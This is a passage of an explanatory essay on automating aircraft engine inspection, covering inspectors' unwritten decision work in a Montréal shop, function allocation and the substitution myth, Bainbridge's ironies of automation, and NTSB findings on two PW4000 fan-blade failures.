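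The researchers list 37 variables that inspectors consider in this decision. The total includes both 14 headings and the 23 entries beneath them, so "repair scheme restrictions" is one variable and the two kinds of restriction under it are two more. Some entries are rules, such as applying the stricter limit to a flaw between two zones. Another analyst could easily have counted 25 or 50. An earlier version of the list, in *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, had 18.

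The variables on the list cover more than the flaw. A few describe the flaw's size, type and position. Others describe the part's history and what it can still take, such as earlier repairs and remaining thickness. Several concern the quality of the evidence, including whether the inspector can reach the area, whether the gauge is worn, how clearly the flaw shows and how close it is to other flaws or to the limit. The rest concern the shop, such as how many parts in the batch have the same problem and whether the review board is overloaded.

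The influence of queue length on inspectors' rulings is uncomfortable, because the queue has no effect on whether a blade is safe. The researchers treat this influence as an ordinary part of the job, and inspectors do have legitimate ways to avoid a referral, such as asking a colleague. But a machine trained or programmed to copy inspectors' rulings exactly would also copy the effects of the queue.

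Not every variable needs to go into a machine. The researchers expected some of the variables about uncertain measurement to disappear once SARA did the measuring. Three inspectors ranked the earlier 18 by importance, but nearly all the variables in the published extract came out as "very high", with the type of flaw at "high". The ranking therefore gives little help in choosing which ones to build in.

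### Seventeen repairs with sandpaper

Under the procedures, inspectors find flaws and polishers remove them, but during one 150-minute observation, the researchers saw an inspector make 17 small repairs with sandpaper.

Inspectors have several reasons for lightly sanding a mark on a part. If they leave a light, harmless scratch, the next person to handle the part may think the inspection missed it. If a doubtful mark disappears after a few strokes, it no longer needs a ruling, a report or review by the board. An official polishing would use up one of the few the part is allowed and could lead to peening and burnishing, so inspectors can see a little sanding as a way to save time and metal.

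Sanding away flaws during inspection also has drawbacks. Inspectors are altering the part they are judging, and they decide by eye and touch whether the flaw is gone. Sanding can smear soft metal over the mouth of a fine crack, making the crack harder to find with dye. And if inspectors remove handling damage without recording it, engineers lose the evidence that something in the shop keeps scratching blades, a pattern inspectors are well placed to notice.

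The count comes from a single session, so it isn't a rate for the shop. It does show that work at the workstation doesn't follow the official division of labour between inspection and repair. A machine that only inspects would find these scratches but not remove them, so the researchers expected SARA to lead to more repair operations.

### What passes between inspectors, polishers and the review board

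Earlier studies of inspection mostly looked at one person inspecting one object. Cabour's team also traced where inspectors get their information and who uses their decisions, and found a lot of conversation that no procedure requires.

Before prescribing a repair, an inspector may ask a polisher whether the area can still be polished without removing too much metal. The polisher knows from experience how much the tool will remove, but the manual gives only the thickness that must remain. Inspectors also sometimes assign a flaw to a repair that the shop doesn't normally use for it, because that repair is already planned. They first check with the repair operators that this is safe. In one case in the thesis, an inspector had damage at a blade's tip removed by a repair that the shop would usually apply elsewhere. The thesis classes this as a deviation from standard procedure for economic reasons.

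Inspectors pass information back to the polishers in writing and by marking the metal. A work order may call for a repair "as marked", and the polisher then looks for the rings drawn on the blade. Some orders name the method, such as cropping the tip, while others let the polisher choose how to remove the damage. Inspectors may add how deep the flaw is, how deep it may be, or that they have already checked a borderline blade and work can continue.

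Cabour counted how often inspectors added specific instructions to one repair, which restores the profile of a blade's front and rear edges. Over nine months the shop applied it to 124 sets of blades, and for 13 of them (10.5%) an inspector had added a note such as "Restore L/E only", meaning the leading, or front, edge. The note saves unnecessary work on the rear edge, but anyone who reads the database later can't tell why that edge was left out. According to Cabour, it may have been acceptable when the inspector first saw it, or the inspector may have repaired it by hand.

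The review board's desks are on the shop floor, and inspectors often walk over and ask instead of filing a report. They also ask each other how they ruled on similar cases, which spares the board a lot of routine questions. But a colleague's old ruling can become a precedent that nobody has reviewed, and one lenient decision can then lead to several more.

Inspectors also tell the production planners when a set is finished or a repair plan has changed, and the planners move people and machines accordingly. Replacing an inspector therefore affects several other jobs. The polisher still needs to know what to remove and how much, and the planner still needs to know what is coming, whether a person or a machine judges the parts.

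### Other studies of manual inspection

The SARA researchers adapted their five stages from Drury's research on inspection. Cabour credits Drury's earlier work and a related study with four reasons why inspectors' information is hard to handle: it comes from many sources, it arrives along parallel paths, the criteria for acceptance are poorly defined, and a diagnosis has to satisfy several criteria at once. All four appear in the Montréal shop, in the conflicting instructions, the double record of repairs, the grey areas and the 37 variables. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not fully independent evidence because Cabour's team knew the earlier work before they started.

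Research in Drury's tradition also provides the numbers that the SARA study lacks. The error rate of 20% to 30% that writers on inspection still quote goes back to work by Drury and Fox in 1975, and misses account for more of the errors than false calls. In laboratory experiments in 1986, Gallwey and Drury found that people detect fewer faults when they have more types to look for, which is worrying for an inspector who has to look for 16 types on one blade. Cabour points out that most such figures come from laboratories and measure whether inspectors succeed, with little about how they decide. The two kinds of study complement each other, but they can't be combined into an error rate for Montréal.

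Inspectors' habits are evidence of what the job demands, but the laboratory work suggests that some of them are worse than the alternative. Drury and a colleague reported that people left to themselves tend to search without a fixed pattern, and several experiments have found that a systematic search is faster and finds more flaws. Training can help; in one industrial case, errors, scrap and rework fell significantly after a firm introduced a programme that made trainees respond actively.

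In *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing*, Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) review earlier research on the subject and report studies of their own. They used task analysis, which breaks a job down into its steps and the knowledge each one requires, to examine two cases of visual inspection of aerospace components in British manufacturing. They found that inspectors need tacit skill most when the standard lacks detail or the task leaves more to personal interpretation.

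This fits the Montréal findings well, since most departures from procedure there occur in the decision, where inspectors have to interpret. Cabour reports an estimate from the same British work that tacit knowledge makes up about 30% of the knowledge inspectors use in the search and about 40% in the decision. Elsewhere the Montréal researchers cite that work for a figure of up to 50%. Knowledge has no natural unit, so any such percentage depends on how finely the analyst divides the job. The finding that inspectors rely more on tacit knowledge in the decision than in the search is more believable than the figures themselves.

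Johnson and colleagues also give grounds for a more sceptical reading, in which inspectors need some of their tacit skill only because standards are vague. Firms could then reduce that need by writing clearer standards, with photographs of typical flaws. Earlier studies they cite found that unclear definitions lead inspectors to develop their own criteria, which may be wrong and can drift over time. Johnson and colleagues add that these criteria may also be as correct and efficient as the official ones, so each practice has to be checked. In Montréal, a clearer standard would supply the missing limit for a class of flaw, but inspectors would still need to consider a blade's repair history.

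Two other studies that Cabour cites, from 2004 and 2009, describe inspectors as rational economic agents who weigh the cost of a mistake, the difficulty of the decision and the likelihood that the object is faulty. Some of what he saw supports this, such as inspectors avoiding expensive repairs. But a model of a lone decision-maker leaves out the polisher and the colleague with a similar case, who often give inspectors the information they need to decide.

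Outside aviation, *Quality control in the optical industry* (2023) used Drury's model to analyse lens inspection in preparation for a training programme. It traced inspectors' main difficulties to the properties of the material, the work situation and the lack of structured training for new workers. This supports the broad claim that inspection is harder than its description suggests, here for very different objects. The study is mainly about what makes the work difficult, so it gives weaker support to the claim that inspectors depart from procedures in the ways seen in Montréal. It also notes that ergonomists in many European countries had largely stopped studying inspection, while research in the United States continued, particularly on aircraft. Much of what researchers know about inspectors may therefore come from aviation.

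Nuclear plants, pipelines and railways need separate evidence. Their inspectors often look for flaws inside a weld or a rail, which they can't feel with a fingertip, so they work from ultrasonic echoes or other signals. The nick and dent test has no direct equivalent there. Those inspectors probably also face worn instruments, borderline readings and incomplete repair histories, but a study of engine blades can't show how they handle these problems.

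### One shop and three kinds of part

The researchers warn that they studied only one organisation. SARA covered three kinds of part, and the article's detailed account is based on observations and experiments with two of them, fan blades and turbine shafts. The inspectors were a convenience sample, made up of those the researchers could reach. But the researchers argue that they did the work in depth and that the shapes of the chosen parts, from open surfaces to cramped corners, are typical of the rest.

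The reply deals with only some of the problem. A part's shape affects how inspectors search and measure, but it has much less to do with how they consult each other, which depends on the shop. If the review board in another plant sat in a different building, inspectors there might file more reports, sand more scratches or let more doubtful parts through. A shop with newer gauges would have less reason to average its readings. But practices that follow from the part or its manual should appear wherever people repair the same engines. For example, any shop that may peen a blade only seven times has to find out how many times it has already been peened.

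Cabour's position between the inspectors and the engineers also affected what he recorded. He examined the decision stage most closely because that was mainly what the engineers needed. This partly explains why the undocumented work he found is concentrated in that stage, although the British studies also suggest that it is. He checked his descriptions with the inspectors as he went along, which protects against misunderstanding but not against things that both he and they overlooked.

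The team had also planned for inspectors to try out SARA. In March 2022, near the end of the project, the employer locked workers out of the plant during a labour dispute, which prevented the trials. The study therefore documents what inspectors did before the machine arrived, and has no observations of them working with it.

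## How a correct task model becomes a wrong specification

The inspectors' unwritten work in Montréal would matter little to a designer if a machine could do the job without it. There is a reasonable argument that it could, and a design team can rely on it without ever stating it:

1. The procedure lists what the job requires.
2. A machine that performs every listed step does the job.
3. Anything the procedure leaves out is unimportant, or exists only because a human does the work and will vanish with the human.

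If these premises are all true, a team can specify an inspection machine from the procedure. The argument is easy to accept because each premise is partly true.

### Testing the premises

Inspectors must carry out every step in the procedure. They have to identify the flaw, find its zone, measure it and compare it with the limit, which nobody on the shop floor may relax. But the designers' argument holds only if the job requires nothing else. Procedures rely on the reader's training, which a machine doesn't have, so a list that is complete enough for an inspector can be incomplete for a programmer.

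Engineers know that documents have gaps. The SARA engineer asked which limit inspectors use when the manual gives none, and told Cabour and colleagues, "If we have this information, we'll code it." This would work for the gaps that engineers notice. A missing limit is easy to notice because it leaves an empty cell in a table, but there is no empty cell where an inspector would check how often the shop has already repaired a blade.

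Whether a machine that performs every step also does the job depends on how the steps fit together. *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity* breaks down the task "the inspector detects a nick on the upper area of the part" into three functions for the system, which are detecting flaws, classifying them, and mapping the part so that the system can recognise each area. Engineers can build and test these functions separately, and each could score very well. Cabour and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which automated systems found up to 98% of flaws with a false alarm rate of about 2%. But the ruling on the nick also depends on facts that none of the three functions handles, such as earlier repairs, and on what the software does when the nick lies in two areas.

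The best evidence on what automation removes is a table in which Cabour's team sorted some of the inspectors' decision variables by whether they would remain after automation. Doubt caused by a worn gauge would disappear because a scanner replaces the gauge, so a designer who wrote software to deal with worn gauges would be wasting effort. Earlier repairs to the damaged area, repairs already planned and limits on repeating a repair would remain, because they are facts about the blade and the shop.

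The team also expected automatic measurement to remove the need for judgement about flaws close to the limit, but scanners have measurement errors too. If the limit is 0.120 mm and a scanner can be wrong by 0.005 mm, a flaw that reads 0.118 mm may be over the limit. The range of doubtful readings is probably narrower than with a hand gauge, and engineers can measure how wide it is, but someone still has to decide what to do with a part whose reading falls inside it.

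The table also lists repairs with sandpaper as likely to disappear, but only the inspector's remedy disappears, not the scratches.

### A nick across two zones

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fan blade has a nick 0.10 mm deep on the line between two zones. The limit is 0.12 mm in zone A and 0.08 mm in zone B, which is more critical. The manual allows one repair in zone B, and the shop used it at the last overhaul.

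A programmer turns the limit table into a rule. The software finds the zone that contains the centre of the flaw, looks up the limit for that zone and accepts the flaw if its depth is within the limit. The centre of this nick is just inside zone A. Its depth of 0.10 is less than the zone A limit of 0.12, so the software accepts the nick and the blade can go back into an engine.

An inspector starts from the same measurement but sees that the nick crosses into zone B, where the stricter limit applies, and is 0.02 mm too deep to leave as it is. The inspector considers a repair, but the computer record and the mark engraved on the blade both show that zone B has already had its one permitted repair. No operation on the repair plan would remove the nick either, so the inspector sends the blade to the review board. The board may still clear the blade after consulting the manufacturer, but the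 inspector has no authority to do so.

The software measured and classified the nick correctly and used the correct limit for zone A. The programmer can improve the rule, but each improvement requires another fact about the work.

| What the software checks | Ruling on the nick | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for the zone containing the flaw's centre | Accept | The nick breaks zone B's limit |
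| The strictest limit of any zone the flaw touches | Repair | Zone B has no repairs left |
| The strictest limit, and past repairs in the computer record | Send to review board | The record may be wrong or incomplete |
| The strictest limit, and past repairs in a record that someone has checked against the engraved marks | Send to review board | A person has to check the marks |

The last row reflects a real limitation, because SARA could not read characters engraved on the metal.

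A test on samples could easily miss the original mistake. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 flaws, of which 20 touch a zone boundary, and the programmer's first rule wrongly accepts 5 of those 20. If the software gets everything else right, it scores 99.5%, although each of the five errors returns to service a part that should have gone to the board. It could even score 100% if the testers worked out the expected answers from the same limit table and also assigned each flaw to the zone containing its centre.

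### The substitution assumption

The substitution assumption is the belief that a machine can take over one step and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Its critics call it the substitution myth. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI tools for user interface designers, describes a persistent myth in the history of technology that a new machine replaces human functions and improves output without fundamentally changing the system.

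The assumption is built into the best-known method of function allocation, the Fitts list, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951. The list, also known as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), consists of 11 statements about whether people or machines perform a certain function better. A designer who uses it gives each function in a job to whichever side does it better. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that most allocation methods still decide mainly by comparing the capabilities of people and machines, and that cost, regulations and workers' health and safety are secondary.

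This comparison works well if the functions are independent, but in inspection they often aren't. A scanner may search a blade's surface better than a person, so the list assigns it the search. But inspectors also look for old polishing marks while they search. If the scanner takes over the search and its specification doesn't include these marks, the inspector who makes the decision loses that information, even though the decision was never automated.

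Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining such lists will not help, because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods would ask of people and machines "How do we make them get along together?" instead of which should do what. It is a good question, but a designer still has to decide which of them measures the flaw. Later methods, such as interdependence analysis, try to answer both questions.

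In model-based systems engineering, engineers describe a system with linked formal models. Hew (2017), in *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"*, observes that current practice lets them naively replace a person with a machine, even though this creates new work for someone, who must make sure the machine is working properly. Hew provides a template that includes this supervision in the model. *Requirements for effective function allocation* similarly argues that dividing a job between people and machines creates extra teamwork, and that each person or machine must be capable of everything it has been given, including its part of the teamwork.

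### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work that automation leaves to people, mainly in process plants, where computers had begun to control production and operators watched over them. Bainbridge considered designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to eliminate the operator from the system. One irony is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems, although she noted that people with data on this were reluctant to publish them. The other is that the operator still has to do whatever the designer "cannot think how to automate". These tasks can be an "arbitrary collection", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

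One task left to the operator is taking over when the automatic system fails. This requires more skill than normal running, since something has already gone wrong, but people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Automation also leaves people with the task of monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A computer may also use more factors, and work faster, than a person can follow, so the person monitoring it can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

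Bainbridge also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to fill the gaps in written procedures.

Sudden takeover is a less serious problem in inspection than in reactor control, because a blade can wait while an inspector thinks, whereas a reactor operator may have only seconds to deal with a fault. The problems with monitoring and fading skills still apply. An inspector who reviews the output of a good machine will mostly see correct results, and no alarm sounds when the machine accepts a nick that it should have sent to the board. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that people need skill to know what to look for when monitoring. In the example above, a reviewer would have to know about zone boundaries and past repairs to see anything wrong with the software's decision.

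### Dividing up the work without studying it

In Bainbridge's account, the machine's abilities determine which tasks the designer automates, so people are left with an arbitrary set. *Function Allocation Considerations in the Era of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Roth, Sushereba, Militello and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for dividing the work more deliberately. Cabour and colleagues' main criticism of earlier practice, taken from this review, is that function allocation methods generally neglect how people do the work now, what it requires and what makes it difficult. Designers should study these first, because otherwise the division of labour can be inefficient, unsafe or unrealistic.

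Roth and colleagues recommend that designers compare several ways of dividing the work and look at performance in both routine and unexpected conditions. They go beyond both MABA-MABA lists and "levels of automation", the tradition of ranking systems by how much the machine does without a person. According to *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), they conclude that function allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between alternatives.

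In the nick example, a designer could have the software rule on every flaw, rule only on flaws within one zone and leave the rest to an inspector, or only measure and leave every ruling to the inspector. The first option is the fastest in routine conditions. But if the computer record of a past repair is missing, software that rules on every flaw may treat the repair as still available, while an inspector may see the engraved mark. A designer who treats "rule on the flaw" as a single function, and asks whether people or machines do it better, will probably not think of the second option, because it splits the function by how difficult the case is.

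### What happens to the leftover steps

The SARA researchers published part of their allocation, which covers seven functions. The machine performs two, people perform one, and they share the other four. One of the machine's two functions is counting how many more repairs each area may have, but even there an inspector validates the number on the screen. Inspectors also have to enter the serial and part numbers by hand and check that the paperwork, the part and the computer record agree. When the machine reports an "unknown" flaw, they decide whether anyone needs to classify it. They can also check eroded edges, which are difficult for the machine.

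In four one-hour meetings with the design engineers, the researchers started from a list of functions based on the fieldwork and worked out what the machine could do. This let them see, before the system was finished, what would be left for people. A team that starts from the procedure would leave most of these functions off its list.

After automation, some of the inspectors' messages to other staff stop, such as warnings to manufacturing engineers about handling damage and notes that prevent needless work on a blade's sound edge. These losses are hard to trace to the inspection machine because their effects appear at other workstations or as a shorter life for the part.

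People may also keep doing a step unofficially. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control. She also described a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Inspectors might similarly run a finger along the edges of blades that a machine has passed. They would catch some of the machine's mistakes without recording them, which would make it look better than it is. Managers who saw the good results might then cut the time inspectors use for these checks.

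Other steps turn into new official work, often for someone else. For example, a scratch that an inspector no longer sands away may need a repair order and a polisher. The review board could also get more work. Cabour and colleagues recommend that the machine send the board the same data inspectors send now, since otherwise board members would have to find out for themselves why a part was rejected.

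Machines can still replace human work. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, argues that a system has replaced part of people's work if it performs tasks they used to do, with fewer hours of human labour and no loss of output or quality. Calling the remaining people "supervisors" does not change that. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats "substitution myth" as proof that automation never saves labour. For example, the robot arms that scan turbine disks at GE Aerospace let the operator do another job during the scan.

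The two positions are compatible. A machine can often take over a step, but the substitution assumption also holds that everything else stays the same, which is often false. A test of whether automation has replaced human work needs to count all the hours, including those the polisher, the board and the unofficial checkers now spend. It also needs to measure quality by more than the limit table, because the software that accepted the nick would have saved time by making a mistake.

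### Task lists for a whole economy

Researchers who want to estimate which jobs AI could do face the same problem on a much larger scale. Many of them use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which is in effect a collection of task models covering about 18,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. The department surveys workers, giving them an existing list of tasks for their occupation. They rate how important each task is in their current job and can add any that are missing. O*NET is therefore a form of work-as-disclosed, shaped by the existing list. An inspector who averages several gauge readings out of habit is unlikely to think of adding that as a task.

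In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) traced six inspection activities to three separate top-level branches of the O*NET classification. Two, including "Inspect equipment to ensure proper functioning", are under the inspection of equipment, structures or material. Three, including "Inspect operational processes", are under monitoring. The sixth, "Disassemble equipment to inspect for deficiencies", is under handling and moving objects. A researcher who looked only at the inspection branch would miss four of the six.

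To solve this, Cai and colleagues reorganised the database. They used a language model to split compound tasks into pairs of a verb and an object, such as "store supplies", and grouped the pairs by meaning, with a good deal of human editing. This produced 15,989 basic activities arranged in family trees. All inspection activities descend from a single entry, "Inspect", because they share the same core steps of perceiving, comparing with a standard and judging. The researchers assume that what is true of one activity is probably true of its relatives. If computer vision can inspect equipment, they argue, it may also be able to inspect shipments or operational processes.

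The new arrangement is more consistent than O*NET's and useful for finding places where AI might be worth trying. Cai and colleagues present the inference as a hypothesis and allow exceptions for individual activities. But the three-part description of inspection is the same task model that failed on the nick. The software perceived a nick 0.10 mm deep, compared it with a limit of 0.12 mm and judged it acceptable. Fan blades and shipments are grouped under "Inspect" because inspecting them involves the same three operations, but the grouping hides differences in what an inspector has to know to choose the right standard.

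Cai and colleagues acknowledge much of this gap. They say that perhaps the most urgent next step is to represent the parts of each activity, and then how those parts depend on one another. They also note that their classification does not distinguish software that automates an activity from software that assists a person doing it. In inspection, this is the difference between a machine that accepts or rejects a part and one that shows an inspector where to look.

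O*NET's main purpose is to help people look for work or plan careers, and its descriptions are probably detailed enough for that. Problems arise when someone reads a short task description as a full account of what a machine would have to do.

### How much a specification may leave out

An engineer could reply that every specification, like every procedure, has to simplify. Simple models also have advantages. De Winter and Dodou (2014) defend the Fitts list as a theory of function allocation that meets the usual criteria for scientific theories, including plausibility, simplicity and generalisability. Engineers can also understand, test and check a simple rule for mistakes more easily than a rule with 37 variables.

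This reply is right that specifications must simplify, but some simplifications are safer than others. Even without information about repairs, the software in the nick example can tell from the shape of the blade when a flaw touches two zones. It could accept only flaws that lie within one zone and meet that zone's limit, and send every other flaw to an inspector. With the invented figures, all 20 boundary flaws would go to an inspector, although the original rule got only 5 of them wrong. Some of those checks would be unnecessary, but the software would no longer accept the nick. This specification still leaves out repair history, but it is safer than the original because it sends inspectors the cases in which that history matters.

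Bainbridge made the related recommendation in 1983 that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A machine that accepts the nick does not meet this recommendation because, unlike one that stops and signals for help, it gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Handing over difficult cases works only if the machine can recognise them. Software can detect a zone boundary, but unless somebody gives it the information, it cannot detect that a repair is missing from its records or that an inspector has just rejected the disk next to the part it is examining. Designers have to learn about these cases from actual inspection work before they can decide whether to code them, hand them over or accept the risk.

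Accepting the risk can be reasonable, because inspectors make many mistakes too, and a machine that is wrong on 5 flaws in 1,000 could be safer overall than the people it replaces. But inspectors' mistakes vary, and another inspector may catch some of them. The faulty rule makes the same mistake on every blade with a nick like this one, in every shop that uses the software, so a rare error can affect many engines before anybody notices it.

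## Inspection systems that failed in use

In the best-documented real failures of machine-assisted inspection, a machine detected signs of a crack in a fan blade, an inspector decided they meant nothing, and the blade later broke in flight. This happened on two United Airlines flights, in 2018 and 2021, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on both. In the invented nick example, by contrast, the software measured the flaw correctly and then made the wrong ruling by itself. The NTSB investigators do not use the terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done, so reading the accidents that way is an interpretation, and there are simpler possible explanations, such as weak sensors and poor training.

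### United 1175 and a warm spot marked "paint"

Some Boeing 777s have Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engines, whose hollow titanium fan blades are about 40 inches long. Cracks can start on the inner walls, where inspectors cannot see or feel them. Around 2005, Pratt & Whitney introduced thermal acoustic imaging to find them. Technicians coat the blade with heat-conducting paint and vibrate it with sound. The two sides of any crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera picks up a warm spot on the surface. A computer enhances the images, and an inspector at a monitor decides what each spot is. Paint that has not stuck properly, or grit inside the blade, can also produce spots. An inspector who cannot tell the difference should send the blade and its images to a process engineer, who can test the blade with ultrasound or X-rays.

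This process depends on the camera recording only heat from the blade, and on inspectors knowing what a crack looks like. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) on the 2018 flight, the company's repair shop in Connecticut had trouble with both. The inspection room had large windows, and on summer afternoons the sun produced ghost images on the scans. The shop outside had no air conditioning, so workers came into the room to cool off, and the scanners captured their heat as well. In summer the room's own air conditioner could not keep it within the test's temperature limits, so the shop added a portable one.

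Each of the two inspectors had received about 40 hours of on-the-job training. The engineers who developed the process trained the first-shift inspector, who then trained the second-shift inspector. Certification in eddy current inspection requires 40 hours in a classroom and 1,200 hours of practice, and certification in ultrasonic inspection requires 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney once offered a course on thermal acoustic imaging, but it kept both inspectors out of the course to work through a backlog of blades.

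The inspectors also never heard what became of the blades they rejected. The shop scrapped a blade if an engineer confirmed a crack, and returned it to the overhaul if the spot turned out to be harmless.

In March 2010 an inspection of a jet engine blade showed a small warm spot, and in July 2015 another showed a larger one in the same place. Both times an inspector attributed the spot to the paint and passed the blade. By the second inspection, a crack in the blade had grown to nearly a tenth of an inch, according to Claims Journal's *How Cracks in Jet Engines Elude Exams, With Deadly Results* (2021). On 13 February 2018, after 1,464 more flights, the blade broke off over the Pacific on the way to Honolulu, and the engine lost most of its inlet and cowling. The crew shut the engine down and landed without injuries.

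The NTSB traced the accident to Pratt & Whitney's classification of the technique as a "new and emerging technology". The company was still classifying it this way after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. Industry practice lets a company use a new inspection technique without a formal training programme. The investigators concluded that the classification allowed Pratt & Whitney to go without formal training and certification, and that the lack of training led the inspector to misjudge the spot. They named the missing feedback from engineers as a contributing factor. They described the ghost images in their account of the facts but did not include them in the probable cause.

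Pratt & Whitney then wrote a training curriculum, put up screens, tinted the windows, upgraded the air conditioner and installed flashing lights to warn shop workers when a test was under way. It also reviewed the imaging records of all 9,606 blades it had inspected. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator required repeated imaging of these blades.

Interpreting the failure through work-as-imagined goes further than the official finding. The procedure suited a room at a steady temperature and an inspector who knew enough to refer doubtful blades. Anyone who spent a July afternoon in the room would have seen that the conditions were different. Inspectors may also have learned to discount warm spots because false images were frequent, but the investigators did not establish this.

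Technicians apply the paint for each test, so a fault in the 2010 coat should not have come back in 2015. A spot that reappears in the same place and is larger probably comes from the metal. The inspector could have seen this by comparing the two images. Inspectors in Montréal make a similar check when they look up a blade's earlier repairs before ruling on a flaw.

### United 328, where the software flagged the crack

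On 20 February 2021 a blade broke off another PW4000 engine about five minutes after take-off from Denver. The engine caught fire, and parts of it fell over about 40 acres of Broomfield, Colorado, including a public park. The crew landed safely and nobody on the aircraft or the ground was hurt.

The shop had imaged this blade in April 2016. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the software identified two faint spots very close to where the crack began. The inspector categorised them as "extraneous" and concluded that they probably came from noise in the camera's sensor or from loose grit. For spots like these, the procedure required the shop either to strip, repaint and retest the blade or to send the images to a team for review. The investigators found no evidence that anyone did either.

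Here the people who wrote the procedure had foreseen that inspectors would meet ambiguous images and had provided for a second look. The second look was part of work-as-prescribed but, as far as the records show, was not done. The investigators did not explain why. Repainting and retesting take time, and the inquiry into the earlier accident had found a backlog at the company's shop, so work pressure is a reasonable guess.

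After the 2018 accident, reviewers re-examined the 2016 images of this blade and accepted the original reading, so the blade stayed in service. The first inspector's training or hurry does not easily explain why the reviewers agreed. They knew that a cracked blade had already passed the test, and they still judged the spots harmless. They had thousands of other records to review, but the images were probably also hard to read.

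The crack was probably not tiny when the inspector saw its traces in 2016. Laboratory examination of the broken surface indicated that the crack took an estimated 3,150 flights to grow from 0.063 to 0.199 inches deep. The blade made 2,979 flights after the inspection, so if the estimate is right, the crack was already slightly more than 0.063 inches deep by then.

The NTSB gave the fatigue failure of the blade as the probable cause. It also listed as contributing factors the inadequate examination that missed the faint signs of cracking and the long gap between examinations. The rules required an overhaul inspection only every 6,500 flights, and this blade failed after less than half that number. Its metal had been weakened during manufacture in 1994, mostly by carbon contamination that probably came from a dirty gas supply and partly by a machining fault, and no inspector could have known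 about either.

### Sensors, training and the second look

The record after 2021 supports the view that the sensor was too weak. Pratt & Whitney added an ultrasonic test that can detect cracks too small for thermal imaging. Regulators now require this test every 275 flights, along with thermal imaging every 1,000 flights. Between the mid-2000s and the introduction of the ultrasonic test, thermal imaging found seven cracked blades and a visual check found one. Inspectors had found nine more by January 2023.

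The newer test still needs interpretation. It produced indications in 102 blades, and engineers cut up 15 of those that looked most likely to be cracked and found cracks in nine. But cutting up the blades showed the engineers which of those indications were real, and the imaging inspectors had no such information about their rejections.

Thermal imaging had produced a spot at the site of the crack in both blades, so a weak sensor does not fully account for the accidents. The imaging was sensitive enough to suggest a crack but not to confirm it or rule it out. Training and feedback affected how well an inspector could judge a spot, and the second look was there for cases the inspector could not settle. Better ultrasonic equipment in 2010 would probably have prevented both accidents, and a working system for doubtful images might have too.

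Both accidents are also evidence against the simple remedy of letting the machine search and a person decide. Pratt & Whitney divided the work this way, but the person deciding had little training, got no answers about past cases and rarely saw a real crack.

Software that presents its findings badly can cause similar trouble. Cabour reports that users of earlier inspection systems similar to SARA could not follow the output and sometimes disagreed with it. This is a designer's account of other projects, which is weaker evidence than an accident investigation. Either the user or the software may be wrong in such a disagreement, and the inspector in 2016 disagreed with software that had flagged a real crack. A person therefore needs some way to check the output, such as the reason for the flag or an earlier image of the same spot.

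Cabour's thesis puts the success rate of digital projects in workplaces at around 30%. It cites research that attributes the failures to ignorance of how varied and complex the work is, and to neglect of human and organisational factors. The figure covers all kinds of digital projects and depends on what counts as success, so it doesn't show how often inspection machines fail.

### Robots on the aircraft's skin

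Robots that crawl over aircraft worked in demonstrations but did not become ordinary hangar equipment. ANDI, a Carnegie Mellon robot that inspected a DC-9 in 1994, carried a camera and an eddy current probe to look for cracks and corrosion. Its developers also tried using neural networks to find the rivets in its images, but the results were poor and they went back to conventional image processing. Plastropoulos and colleagues describe a successor, CIMP, which its makers put on top of a Boeing 747 in a Northwest Airlines hangar in Minneapolis.

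The idea behind crawler robots was that an inspector's job on an aircraft's skin is largely to move a sensor along a path. Crawlers do this well, and they can press a probe against the metal. This makes them better than other robots for eddy current, ultrasonic and some heat-based methods. But most aircraft inspection is visual, so the crawlers were best suited to a minority of the work.

The crawlers also did not remove the need for a person. Most of those that followed ANDI were remotely controlled and tied to a cable, so somebody had to set up the robot, and an engineer still spent time on each row of rivets while steering it. Later designs improved in some respects. Lufthansa Technik presented a crawler in 2014 that heated carbon-fibre panels and looked for cracks with a thermal camera. A 2019 robot that clung to the surface by vortex suction could carry 5.9 kilograms, while an earlier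 robot of the same type could carry 0.2 kilograms. Yet a more recent climbing robot still needed an operator and had no navigation sensors.

No official body investigated why airlines passed over the robots of the 1990s, because there had been no accident. Plastropoulos and colleagues list reasons why hangars are slow to adopt automation today. Regulators demand exhaustive validation of each new process, smaller repair firms struggle with the cost, old computer systems and paper task cards make data harder to use, and technicians may fear for their jobs. They also mention that many inspections rely on engineers' experience. Cost and approval may well be enough to explain why airlines passed over the crawlers. A mismatch with the work would make the costs harder to justify, because a firm would have to validate and buy a machine that replaced only part of a person's task. This last argument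 is an inference, though it fits the facts.

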